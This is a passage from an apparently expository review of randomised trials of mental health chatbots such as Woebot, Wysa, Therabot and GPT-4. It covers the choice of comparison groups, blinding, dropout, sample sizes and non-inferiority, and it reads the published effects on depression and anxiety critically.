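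That argument is weaker for a trial that recruits through social media, because those volunteers wait only because the researchers make them. Rand, Menichetti and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps*, rejected a waiting list for their planned Norwegian trial partly for this reason. Places on an app are not scarce, so they had no plausible reason to give participants for waiting. The benefit of digital tools is uncertain even for people who are already waiting for face-to-face therapy. *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Alleviating Depression and Anxiety* reviewed eight studies of such people and found that symptoms fell, but no more than in those who only waited or who had a self-help book.

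### Questionnaires and reading material

An assessment-only group answers the same questionnaires without the promise of a chatbot later. This avoids the problem of waiting, but some participants will be disappointed and may leave or look for help elsewhere. Answering frequent questions may also help participants in itself. Goldberg and colleagues point out that one research team might class daily mood monitoring as no treatment and another as a minimal active treatment.

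Giving the comparison group reading material controls for the effect of basic advice. A self-help book can reduce depression slightly, so outperforming one is a harder test for a chatbot than outperforming a waiting list. But a book doesn't send reminders or reply, and people who signed up to try an AI therapist may expect little from a PDF. A chatbot's advantage over reading material could therefore come from its novelty or from its users' greater hope of improving.

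The meaning of "usual care" needs checking in each trial report, because Goldberg and colleagues found that it can range from permission to seek treatment elsewhere to a course of medication and psychotherapy.

*Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression* counted how often digital treatments outperformed their comparison groups on at least one outcome. They did so in all nine studies that used only a waiting list, six of the eleven that used only usual care and four of the six that used an active control. The numbers are small, and doing better on one outcome among several is an easy standard to meet.

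### An app designed to do nothing

A digital placebo looks like a treatment but lacks the part that researchers think works. Rand and colleagues plan to compare two Norwegian self-help apps with a placebo app that offers a few minutes of concentration games each day. It will match the real apps in length, reminders, progress tracking and visual design. Its introductory videos will explain that attention training can relieve anxiety and depression. Some research supports this, but the researchers expect these games to be too slight to help. They will test beforehand whether people find the placebo credible. If the games do help a little, the real apps will look less effective than they are, a risk the researchers accept.

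People given placebo apps improve noticeably. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 trials and found that PHQ-9 scores in the placebo groups improved by 0.44 (interval 0.29 to 0.59). The improvement was 0.69 among people with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder and 0.30 among non-patients. The non-patient figure is very close to the fall in the Spring Health pilot. For anxiety, *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2025) found an improvement of 0.28 across 32 trials.

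People given an inert app also recover naturally and their scores regress to the mean, so not all of this is a placebo effect. The 2026 review had no untreated groups, so it could not separate these causes. Measuring the placebo effect would take a trial with three groups: one given the chatbot, one given the inert app and one given neither. The placebos also varied widely. One type was a locked app with little more than a survey and a short video, while another replaced trauma treatment with stress-reduction training, which may well help.

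An inert chatbot is especially hard to design because a program that listens politely already offers support. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* holds that psychotherapy trials have no true placebo. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes an estimate, based on trials of supportive talking without specific techniques, that nearly a third of the improvement in depression is spontaneous and nearly half comes from non-specific factors, which would leave only about a fifth for the techniques. A placebo that also listens suits a trial of whether the CBT exercises add anything, but people who think feeling heard is part of the treatment will object that subtracting the placebo's effect removes a real benefit.

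### Another chatbot or a human therapist

Comparing two chatbots works best when they differ in only one respect. If one version includes cognitive restructuring and the other leaves it out, the difference in results between the groups shows how much that exercise contributes. But the trial can't show whether either version is better than no treatment, so similar results could mean that neither works.

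Human therapy is the most demanding comparison, and the most relevant for patients who could have either. But it differs from a chatbot in many ways, including cost, hours and the therapist's judgement, so a gap in results between the groups is hard to trace to one cause. Such comparisons have been rare. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* reviewed fourteen trials of digital treatments. About half used a waiting list or usual care, the rest used a sham, and only one included an active treatment.

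### Expectation, blinding and payment

In a drug trial, identical pills can keep patients from knowing what they are taking, which is called blinding. Chatbot users can see what they've been given, so Rand and colleagues will use partial blinding. Participants will know which app they have but not what the other groups received, so someone playing the concentration games may not realise that the games are the placebo. The researchers analysing the data won't know which group is which until they have finished.

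Participants' expectations can still differ between groups, so researchers should ask each person early on how much they expect to improve. Goldberg and colleagues argue that trial teams must show that expectations match, and that a placebo that fails this test belongs in a weaker class of comparison.

The word "blinded" in a trial report can also mislead. In nine of Hosono and colleagues' 30 depression trials, the researchers or assessors were blinded but the participants were not. This does little to prevent bias on a self-report questionnaire, because participants rate their own symptoms. Clinicians' ratings are no better if the clinicians know who received which treatment. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression*, which covers 198 trials, found larger effects with unblinded assessors than with self-report or blinded observers.

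Paying participants can affect both how much they use a chatbot and how they answer questionnaires. Spring Health paid participants $50 for each week in which they used the chatbot for at least an hour, or $30 for at least half an hour, and they could earn up to $275. Three-quarters reached the recommended two hours over the fortnight, but some admitted using the app mainly for the money, so it is hard to infer from their usage how long unpaid users would stay. Graupensperger and colleagues add that the payments may have influenced how people rated their symptoms. Rand and colleagues will pay participants about $50 for completed questionnaires regardless of how much they use the app, which encourages them to answer without paying them to use the app.

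### Dropout and missing scores

Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start, but unequal dropout can undo that. Suppose 95 of 100 people on a waiting list answer the final questionnaire because they get access to the chatbot afterwards. In the chatbot group, only 70 of 100 answer, and most of the other 30 left because it wasn't helping. An analysis of only the people who answered would overstate the chatbot's benefit.

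Older trials often filled in missing scores with a method called last value carried forward. If a woman scores 16 at the start and 12 in week four, then drops out, the researchers enter 12 as her final score. This assumes her score would not have changed, and treating that guess as a measurement makes the result look more certain than it is. When a trial has only one follow-up, the researchers enter the baseline score for anyone who misses it. Cunningham and colleagues repeated their main analyses this way at a reviewer's suggestion and found the same pattern.

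In multiple imputation, a statistical model predicts each missing score from what researchers know about the person, such as age, earlier scores and group, and adds random variation to the prediction. Repeating this perhaps twenty times produces twenty complete datasets. Researchers analyse each one and combine the results, and differences between the results widen the confidence interval.

A mixed model estimates the average change from every score that people provided, without filling in missing ones, and allows each person a different starting level. Graupensperger and colleagues used one in their pilot, but missing scores were a minor problem there because 92 of the 96 people answered at two weeks.

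Multiple imputation and mixed models usually assume that people with missing scores did about as well as similar people who stayed. Neither method corrects for someone who left because she suddenly got worse and never reported it. Researchers can test how much this matters by assuming that the missing people did worse than predicted. If 30 of 100 chatbot users had missing scores and each did 4 points worse than predicted, the group's average improvement would shrink by 1.2 points, enough to erase many of the differences that chatbot trials look for.

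### How many participants a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the effect:

*n* per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 80%. Suppose researchers expect *d* = 0.5 against a waiting list. The formula gives 15.7 / 0.25, or about 63 people per group, and a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation raises this to 64. Against an active control they might expect only *d* = 0.2, which requires 15.7 / 0.04, or about 390 per group. If a fifth of participants don't answer the final questionnaire, the researchers must recruit about 80 per group for the waiting-list comparison and 490 for the active control.

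Rand and colleagues assumed an effect of 0.3, which takes 176 people per group to detect for a single outcome. Their trial has two main outcomes, and not every participant will have both anxiety and depression, so the figure rose to 300 per group in a simulation. They plan to recruit 1,000 people across three groups.

A small team can afford a waiting-list trial but rarely an active-comparison trial large enough to detect a small effect. If it runs an active comparison with 64 people per group and the true effect is 0.2, it has about a one in five chance of a significant result. The observed effect would have to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a trial that found a significant benefit would exaggerate it by at least 70%. This fits the psychotherapy literature, where the same analysis of 198 trials found considerably smaller effects in trials with at least 50 patients per group.

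### Why a tie is not equivalence

Suppose 30 people use a chatbot and 30 see a therapist, and the chatbot group finishes an average of 1 point worse on the PHQ-9. With a standard deviation of 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 points better to 3.5 points worse. The difference is not significant, but this doesn't show that the chatbot works as well as the therapist, because the data are also compatible with it being substantially worse. The smaller the trial, the more likely it is to miss a real difference.

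A non-inferiority trial tests whether a treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. Researchers decide in advance on the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. If the margin is 2 points, the whole confidence interval must lie below a loss of 2 points, so the trial of 60 people does not show non-inferiority. With 300 people in each group and the same 1-point deficit, the interval would run from 0.2 to 1.8 points worse. The chatbot would then count as non-inferior even though it was significantly worse than the therapist, which might be acceptable for a treatment that is cheap and available at night.

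The result of a non-inferiority trial depends heavily on its margin. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* reports a pooled effect of 0.63 for psychotherapy, which fell to 0.31 once researchers excluded waiting-list trials and trials at risk of bias and adjusted for publication bias. On a scale with a standard deviation of 5 points, 0.31 is about 1.6 points. A chatbot could therefore pass a trial with a 2-point margin while doing no better than the comparison groups in those trials.

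When people abandon their assigned treatment or use the other group's, the groups become more alike. This usually makes it harder to show that a chatbot works in an ordinary trial, but easier for it to pass a non-inferiority trial. Researchers therefore often report a separate analysis of the people who followed their assigned treatment alongside the intention-to-treat result. They also need reason to believe that the human therapy worked in their trial, since a chatbot can easily match therapy that has failed.

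### Preregistration and the developer's part

A trial with ten unrelated outcomes and a useless chatbot has a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Preregistration guards against this. Before they see any results, researchers publish their main outcome, when they will measure it and how they will analyse it, so readers can tell whether the headline outcome was the planned one. In Cunningham and colleagues' waiting-list experiment, the only significant overall difference was on a measure they had not planned, the share of people drinking within safe limits. They reported this openly, so readers can give it less weight. Rand and colleagues describe their trial as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist, which makes a disappointing result much harder to hide.

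Most of the researchers on the Spring Health pilot worked for the company. Early tests of a product almost always involve its developers, who know the system and can fix it, and the company revised this chatbot between three successive groups of participants. But developers also have a financial interest in decisions that affect the result, such as the comparison group, the main outcome and whether to publish. Preregistration limits some of these choices, but a company can still choose a waiting list as the comparison group. A favourable result from a developer's trial is therefore more convincing once an independent team has repeated it against a stronger comparison.

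## Trials against waiting lists and plain information

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot. The trial assigned 70 university students in the United States either to use Woebot or to a comparison group that was given something to read. The research team came from Stanford's medical school and Woebot Labs, the company that made the program.

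### Woebot and Tess

The researchers advertised on social media for students who felt depressed or anxious. They judged 45 of the 115 confirmed sign-ups to be bots, which left 70 people. A computer assigned 34 of them to Woebot for two weeks and 36 to a US National Institute of Mental Health e-book on depression in college students. The e-book covers symptoms, treatments and helplines.

Woebot began each conversation by asking what was going on and how the student felt, then taught an idea from CBT through a short video or a word game. On the first day it described itself as closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person. Students had about twelve conversations each, none much longer than ten minutes, so the average student spent at most about two hours on the program.

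After two weeks, the average PHQ-9 score, adjusted for starting scores, was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the e-book group, a difference of 2.5 points (*d* = 0.44). The published standard errors imply an interval of roughly 0.4 to 4.6 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or nearly as large as the usual threshold for an important change. Anxiety was slightly higher in the Woebot group (17.4 against 16.8), but chance could easily explain the difference. Among students who answered the final questionnaire, anxiety fell significantly in both groups, so without the e-book group the fall would have been attributed to Woebot.

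The anxiety scores look odd. They averaged 18 to 19 at the start, on a scale with a maximum of 21, though the same students' depression scores were only moderate on average. The Woebot group's standard deviation of 5.9 is also hard to reconcile with that maximum, because it would require something like four-fifths of the group scoring 21 and the rest about 6. Perhaps someone coded the four answers as 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, which would add 7 points to every total. This would not change the difference between the groups, but the paper's statement that three-quarters of the students had severe anxiety would be wrong.

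Students with the e-book were also more likely to skip the final questionnaire (31% against 9%). The researchers filled the gaps by multiple imputation, but nobody knows why those students left. The trial overestimates Woebot's advantage if they had recovered and lost interest, and underestimates it if they had got worse. The team did not register the trial in advance because it considered the students a nonclinical population, although nearly half of them had moderately severe or severe depression scores.

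Im and Woo report that in a 2018 trial, students who exchanged text messages with Tess for two to four weeks finished with significantly lower depression and anxiety. The anxiety result differs from Woebot's. Across the fourteen studies in Im and Woo's review, depression fell fairly consistently in the short term, but anxiety fell in only some trials.

*App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, published in April 2026 after Woebot's app had closed, compared Woebot, Tinnibot (a chatbot for people with tinnitus) and a waiting list, with about 105 people in the analysis. Over two months, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.0 points with Woebot and 3.1 with Tinnibot, and rose by 0.4 on the waiting list. Regression to the mean could explain a good part of the fall with Tinnibot, because its users started at 12.0, against 9.3 on the waiting list. They finished at 8.9, close to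 the waiting list's 9.6.

### Wysa for people awaiting NHS therapy

A later trial recruited people already waiting for treatment. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) offered Wysa to patients referred to NHS Talking Therapies in London. The team, which included Wysa staff, planned to recruit 480 people, enough to detect a difference of 2 PHQ-9 points.

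Approval came late and the funding had a fixed end date, so recruitment lasted four and a half months instead of seven. The researchers screened 2,161 patients and randomised 76, assigning two to Wysa for every one assigned to the comparison group. After twelve weeks, they had final scores for 30 patients in the Wysa group and 16 in the comparison group.

Depression scores fell by 2.6 points in both groups. After adjustment for starting scores, Wysa users scored 0.3 points worse, with an interval from 2.8 points better to 3.4 worse. Anxiety scores fell by 2.3 points with Wysa and 3.7 without it, and the interval for the difference also included zero. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the study provides no evidence that Wysa treats depression, but say the small sample may be the reason. They are right to be cautious, because the interval for depression includes a benefit larger than the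 one the trial was designed to detect.

Patients in both groups had nearly six sessions of NHS therapy on average during the twelve weeks. The trial therefore tested whether Wysa adds anything to therapy, which is a harder test than comparing it with no treatment. The groups also differed by chance in how long they had waited, with an average of 87 days for Wysa users and 43 for the others. Only four people completed an interview about the app, and they disagreed about its tone. One found it free of judgement, while another thought it might sound sarcastic to someone in a vulnerable state.

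### How the Therabot trial worked

The best-known evidence on generative chatbots is the Therabot trial, which Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Its registry entry, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, gives a start date of March 2024, so the results are for a program built on the language models of that time.

The team recruited adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They sorted the 210 who qualified into three groups, for depression, generalised anxiety and a high risk of eating disorders, and randomised people within each group. In all, 106 people got Therabot and 104 went on a waiting list. Many had more than one problem, with 142 meeting the trial's criteria for depression, 116 for anxiety and 89 for eating-disorder risk. Participants qualified by reporting clinically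 significant symptoms themselves, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), although Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes them as diagnosed.

Therabot used a large language model that the researchers had trained further on therapist-patient conversations that experts wrote to imitate CBT sessions. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the trial by Robert Meadows, reports that more than 100,000 hours of work went into the program. The software sent the model each user message along with the conversation so far and a set of instructions. If it detected suicidal thoughts, it displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

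The app prompted users every day for four weeks. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. People on the waiting list got access after week eight.

Staff read the chatbot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. Users sent about 260 messages each, so staff intervened roughly once every 900 messages. That rate is low, but the trial tested a chatbot supervised by a clinical team, and people who download an app don't get that supervision.

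Participants used Therabot for an average of 6.18 hours, which Jacobson likens to about eight therapy sessions. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where the team works, gives this as the total for four weeks, but one person used Therabot on 60 days, so the usage figures must cover a longer period. Participants sent between 1 and 1,557 messages each.

### Therabot's results and the 51% figure

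At four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 on the waiting list. At eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. The effect of being offered Therabot is the difference:

four weeks: 6.13 − 2.63 = 3.50 points

eight weeks: 7.93 − 4.22 = 3.71 points

If these figures describe the 142 people with depression, split about evenly between the two groups, the first difference, 3.5 points, has an interval of about 1.5 to 5.5 points. Most people with moderate symptoms would notice a 3.5-point improvement. Nearly all of Therabot's advantage appeared in the first month. In the second month, Therabot users improved by a further 1.80 points and people on the waiting list by 1.59.

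Dartmouth's publicity led with a 51% average reduction in depressive symptoms, and *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats it. This is the fall within the Therabot group alone, and the 2025 announcement links it to the eight-week results. The group's average score fell by 7.93 points, which is 51% of about 15.5, so it presumably started at about 15.5. If the waiting-list group started at the same level, its fall of 4.22 points was a 27% reduction. Therabot would then account for the other 24 percentage points, less than half of the advertised figure.

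*Anna vs. Judith*, a trial from June 2026, shows how much a fall in symptoms within one group can mislead. It compared two AI-delivered treatments for social anxiety disorder, one based on CBT and one on psychodynamic therapy, with a waiting list. Generalised anxiety, a secondary outcome, fell significantly in both treatment groups, by 0.43 standard deviations with CBT and 0.71 with psychodynamic therapy. The advantages over the waiting list were only 0.06 and 0.12 standard deviations, neither significant. On depression, CBT outperformed the waiting list by 1.7 PHQ-9 points and psychodynamic therapy by 0.1, but these differences were not significant either.

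The Therabot trial assigned nobody to a clinician, so it can't support the claim in NHPR's *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) that bots with the right training can deliver therapy at least as effectively as human clinicians. Jacobson called the trial's results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but that comparison relies on other studies, which recruited different patients in different ways.

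The team measured anxiety with the GAD-Q-IV, to which the GAD-7's thresholds don't apply. The GAD-Q-IV has no established threshold for a meaningful change, so the result can be judged only by effect size. Therabot's advantage was *d* = 0.84 at four weeks (interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 at eight. On a scale of concerns about weight, its advantage was 0.82 at four weeks (0.26 to 1.37) and 0.63 at eight. Both four-week effects are large by Cohen's convention, but their intervals range from small to very large.

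### Criticisms of Therabot and the trials that follow it

Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, objected to the trial in a letter that MindSite News published as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. She pointed out that Therabot's developers had tested their own product and that the comparison group did nothing. She argued that talking about one's problems usually helps, even if it is to a friend, a pet or a journal. She added that people want other things from therapy besides lower symptom scores, such as self-understanding and better relationships.

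Heinz and Jacobson don't seem to have answered the letter directly. But in its summary of the trial, their centre calls for an active control and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy, which largely concedes her point about the waiting list. The objection about developers is now stronger, because the two researchers have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the program into use. Her last point fairly describes what therapy is for, but a trial meant to reduce symptoms can still succeed by that measure.

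The Mental Elf reviews the design more favourably. Only seven people withdrew or were lost to follow-up over eight weeks, so dropout can't have distorted the result much. The team also tried to contact both groups equally often. Meadows's main complaints are that participants knew which group they were in and that about 27% were already receiving other treatment. The lack of blinding matters a good deal when people rate their own symptoms. The additional treatment is a smaller problem, because random assignment should have spread those patients across both groups.

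He also notes that about 60% of participants had a university degree, and that people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist probably view AI favourably. These facts don't undermine the comparison between the groups, but a less educated or more sceptical patient might not gain 3.5 points.

A second trial of Therabot would resolve more than further debate about the first. Dawn reported that the Dartmouth team planned to compare Therabot with conventional therapies, and the Geisel School of Medicine quotes Heinz on pilot studies in new groups, including people who use cannabis and also have anxiety and depression. In July 2026, Dartmouth said several trials were finishing or about to start, but gave no results.

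A month later, Therabot was still available only in research studies, and Heinz could not tell Valley News (2026) when or whether it would reach the market. He also said that the team had trained its own model from scratch, whereas the 2025 paper describes further training an existing language model. He may have been speaking loosely, or the current Therabot may differ from the one in the trial. If it does differ, the published results apply to it less directly.

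### One hour with GPT-4

Therabot took years to build, but Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, tested a general-purpose model with at most about a page of instructions. In January 2024 they randomised 60 Afghan women, all educated and able to chat in English, to three groups of 20. One group talked to GPT-4 for an hour. Another talked to GPT-4 with instructions to listen supportively, use simple language, and avoid judgement, intrusive questions and traumatic memories. The third group was on a waiting list.

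When a woman wrote that she felt depressed, plain GPT-4 said that it was unable to provide the help she needed and that she should talk to a professional or someone she trusted. The listening version sympathised first, then also recommended a professional, and finally offered to keep her company and hear more.

The researchers used the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which has 14 questions and a maximum score of 42, the day before the chat and a week after it. Scores fell by 2.60 points in the listening group, rose by 1.65 on the waiting list and rose by 3.15 with plain GPT-4. The listening version's advantage over the waiting list was therefore 4.25 points (*d* = 0.74). With 20 people per group, the confidence interval for *d* is about 0.1 to 1.4.

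The rise in scores with plain GPT-4 was statistically significant, and Sahab and colleagues suggest that its lack of empathy may have made the women feel worse. This is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The plain GPT-4 group did only 1.5 points worse than the waiting list, and the published intervals are consistent with anything from about 2 points better to 5 points worse. The plain group also started with the lowest scores and the listening group with the highest, so regression to the mean would move both groups in the directions observed. Also, 40 of the 60 women took part in another study by the same team, which may have affected their answers.

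Even so, unlike most of these trials, the pilot had two groups use the same model for the same hour, so novelty and time spent typing can't explain the 5.75-point difference between them. If the difference holds up in a larger trial, it would mean that a few sentences of instructions can determine whether a general-purpose chatbot helps.

### Six months with an app in Mexico

In the largest of these trials, reported in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied Mindsurf, a commercial app that combines an AI conversational agent trained on CBT techniques with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. Users can talk freely to the agent, which also directs them to exercises.

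The researchers used Facebook and Instagram to recruit 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress, excluding those with higher incomes or graduate degrees. Half got the app free immediately, and the other half had to wait six months. The researchers had no financial ties to the company and filed their analysis plan before collecting data. About 95% of the women answered the survey at one month and 82% at six months, with no sign that one group dropped out more than the other.

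Access to the app lowered depression scores on the PHQ-8 by about 1.5 points, an effect of 0.31 standard deviations at one month and 0.27 at six. Anxiety on the GAD-7 improved by about 0.20 standard deviations throughout. Across the follow-ups, 50% of women with the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without it, a difference of about one woman in eight. The average change was small, so many of these women probably moved only a point or two across the cutoff of 10. Severe depression was also less common in the app group, by 2.7 percentage points, which is some reassurance that there wasn't a group of women who got much worse while the average improved.

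Angelucci and colleagues checked more carefully than most whether participants were just giving the answers the researchers wanted. They told a random subset of the women what they expected to find, and this did not increase the effect. They also asked outside experts to predict the results. The experts expected overall mental health to improve by about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations in the first two months, less than half the improvement the trial found.

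The improvement lasted although most women stopped using the app. The share using it fell from 82% in the first week to 36% by the eighth and about 10% by the end. Total use averaged four hours. The researchers think that women picked up useful habits early, such as better sleep routines, and no longer needed the app. To test this, they chose some women at random at three months to keep full access until six. Use rose by 39%, but mental health was no better. However, the researchers' summary, *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (2026), reports that only 22% of women were still active at three months, so any benefit from the extension would have been limited to a minority and hard to detect in the average.

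Women with the app were also more likely to see a therapist, by about 5 percentage points in a given month. This can't explain much of the result, because even if therapy had lowered each extra patient's score by 5 points, the group average would have fallen by only a quarter of a point.

The chatbot's contribution is harder to determine, and a version of Mindsurf without the agent might have done as well. Women spent most of their time in the app on conversations with the agent and guided exercises, and the researchers could not read the conversations. The paper also describes Mindsurf's effect as similar to Therabot's, which it reports as 1.5 PHQ-9 points, but the published score changes give Therabot an advantage of 3.5 points.

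### What a lead over a waiting list can establish

| Chatbot and source | Sample | Duration | Comparison | Effect on depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, Fitzpatrick and colleagues | 70 students | 2 weeks | E-book | 2.5 PHQ-9 points better |
| Woebot and Tinnibot, *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* | About 105 people with tinnitus | 2 months | Waiting list | Falls larger by 2.3 and 3.4 PHQ-9 points |
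| Wysa, Meinert and colleagues | 76 NHS patients, 46 analysed | 12 weeks | Waiting list, with therapy in both groups | 0.3 PHQ-9 points worse, not significant |
| Therabot, The Mental Elf | 210 adults | 8 weeks, the first 4 with prompts | Waiting list | 3.5 PHQ-9 points better, then 3.7 |
| Two AI therapies, *Anna vs. Judith* | People with social anxiety disorder | To the end of treatment | Waiting list | 1.7 and 0.1 PHQ-9 points better, neither significant |
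| GPT-4 with listening instructions, Sahab and colleagues | 60 women across three groups | One hour, follow-up a week later | Waiting list | 4.25 points better on a 42-point scale of anxiety and depression |
| Plain GPT-4, Sahab and colleagues | The same 60 women | The same | Waiting list | 1.5 points worse on that scale, probably chance |
| Mindsurf, Angelucci and colleagues | 1,964 women | 6 months | Waiting list | About 1.5 PHQ-8 points better |

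These trials make it likely that offering a chatbot to volunteers with raised symptoms lowers their depression scores by a few points more than offering them nothing. The Mexican trial provides the strongest evidence because of its size and its independence from the developer, and it found one of the smaller effects. The evidence that chatbots reduce anxiety is weaker, since Therabot and Mindsurf reduced it but Woebot and the two therapies for social anxiety did not clearly do so.

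A small gain over no treatment may be reason enough for a health service with nothing else to offer to try a cheap program, but it is a poor reason to replace a treatment that already works. Comparisons with waiting lists also tend to make effects look larger. Only one of these trials, the comparison between two versions of GPT-4, can separate the effect of the conversation from that of the hope and attention that come with any new treatment, and its sample was only 40 women.

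The design also limits how long researchers can compare the two groups, because the comparison ends once people on the waiting list receive the chatbot. This happened at eight weeks in the Therabot trial and six months in the Mindsurf trial. Depression often returns after a year or more, and a trial that has given everyone the chatbot by then can't show whether it delayed the next episode.

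## Trials against active alternatives

In other trials, the comparison group too had something to spend time on and hope to benefit from, such as a workbook, another program or a therapist.

### The same material without the chat

The closest comparison gives the control group the same advice without the conversation. In a trial of the chatbot Limbic Care with 540 adults, the comparison group got PDF workbooks that covered the same material. This is a harder test than the first Woebot trial, where the comparison group got an e-book that wasn't a course of exercises. If both groups learn the same techniques, any difference in their symptoms has to come from the format, such as the replies, the reminders or the novelty of talking to a machine.

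Even a trial of 540 people is small for this purpose. Split evenly, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, or about 1.2 PHQ-9 points if the standard deviation is 5. If the conversation itself lowered scores by 1 point, as in the invented breakdown of a chatbot's effect given earlier, a trial of this size would miss the effect about one time in three. Whether researchers measure use or symptoms also matters, since people could use a chatbot for longer than a PDF without their depression improving any more.

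### Two chatbots side by side

Woebot's makers compared a generative version of their program with the scripted one in a two-week, double-blind trial of 160 people. Double blinding can work when both groups use what looks like the same app, but it is close to impossible when one group gets a book. Campellone (2025) concluded that generative AI, with the right safeguards, can be part of a digital treatment while preserving the user's experience and relationship with the program. This conclusion concerns safety and acceptability. The trial had no untreated group, and with about 80 people per version, it could reliably detect only a medium or larger difference in symptoms (about 0.44 standard deviations).

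Two British trials, mostly of students, compared ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, with MYLO, a newer scripted chatbot that helps users think through a problem by asking about it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two trials in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* and found no reliable advantage for MYLO. The estimates slightly favoured ELIZA, by 0.17 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, but the interval for each ran from more than half a standard deviation in MYLO's favour to more than 0.9 in ELIZA's. These intervals are too wide to show whether either program works better, and they leave open the possibility that being asked questions is most of what helps.

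*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative chatbots with each other and with a group that used neither. One was ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused brief therapy, in which the therapist asks what the patient hopes for and helps them find a small step towards it. The other was ordinary ChatGPT, running mostly on the GPT-4o model of late 2024. The researchers enrolled 185 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment and analysed 147 of them: 44 with ChatMind, 60 with ChatGPT and 43 who only answered questionnaires. Both chatbot groups were to have nine conversations over three weeks. The researchers gave the ChatGPT users no special prompt and told them only to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to an AI therapist.

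Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind (*d* = 0.47, interval 0.11 to 0.84) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.44, interval 0.06 to 0.82) than in the questionnaire-only group. People with moderate symptoms would probably notice changes of that size. Kuta and colleagues use a stricter threshold of 3.3 points and consider both changes too small to matter. They seem to have swapped two numbers, since the study they cite gives 3.3 for the GAD-7 and 3.7 for the PHQ-9, but both changes are also below 3.7.

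The evidence for these differences is thin. ChatMind's advantage was significant (*p* = 0.046) after correction for eight planned tests, but those tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only a benefit. The usual two-tailed test with the same correction would have given about 0.09. ChatGPT's advantage came from an unplanned, uncorrected comparison. Neither chatbot did significantly better than questionnaires alone on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale, which also measures how much low mood interferes with daily life.

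Only 92 of the 147 people answered the final questionnaire, and those who were keener on AI at the start were more likely to do so. The questionnaire-only group also resembled a waiting list. Its members received access to ChatMind, the only reward for taking part, after the three weeks, and the researchers had asked them not to use any chatbot for psychological help until then.

The difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT on the PHQ-9 was 0.19 points, with an interval from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's. That range is too wide to show that either program is better or that they are equally effective. The researchers, who present the study as a pilot, planned for at least 26 people per group because they based their calculation on a very large effect (*d* = 1.24) from a trial of human therapy. The study does provide some direct evidence about a general-purpose chatbot,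 which most trials don't test. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people completed every session, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group. Kuta and colleagues suspect that ChatMind's promo code and fixed session format put some users off.

### A book club

The comparison activity can also be unrelated to the chatbot's subject. In a twelve-month trial with 400 people, one group used Rosie, a chatbot about maternal health, and the other joined a book club. At the end, the groups differed by 0.10 points on the GAD-7 and 0.23 on the PHQ-9, with each group scoring lower on one of the two scales.

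Rosie's makers did not build it as therapy, and most participants had little room to improve, with median starting scores of 2 and 3 on the two questionnaires. A book club may also lift people's mood, since it brings company and a reason to read. The trial is reasonable evidence that a health-information chatbot does little for the mood of people who are mostly well, but it has almost no bearing on chatbots that treat depression.

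### Comparisons with human care

Most of the trials that compare a chatbot with human help are small or indirect. Hawke, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, describe a four-week trial in which adolescents used either Woebot or a clinician-led CBT group. It reported Woebot as non-inferior, but with no effect size or significance test. This is weak evidence without a confidence interval to compare with a non-inferiority margin.

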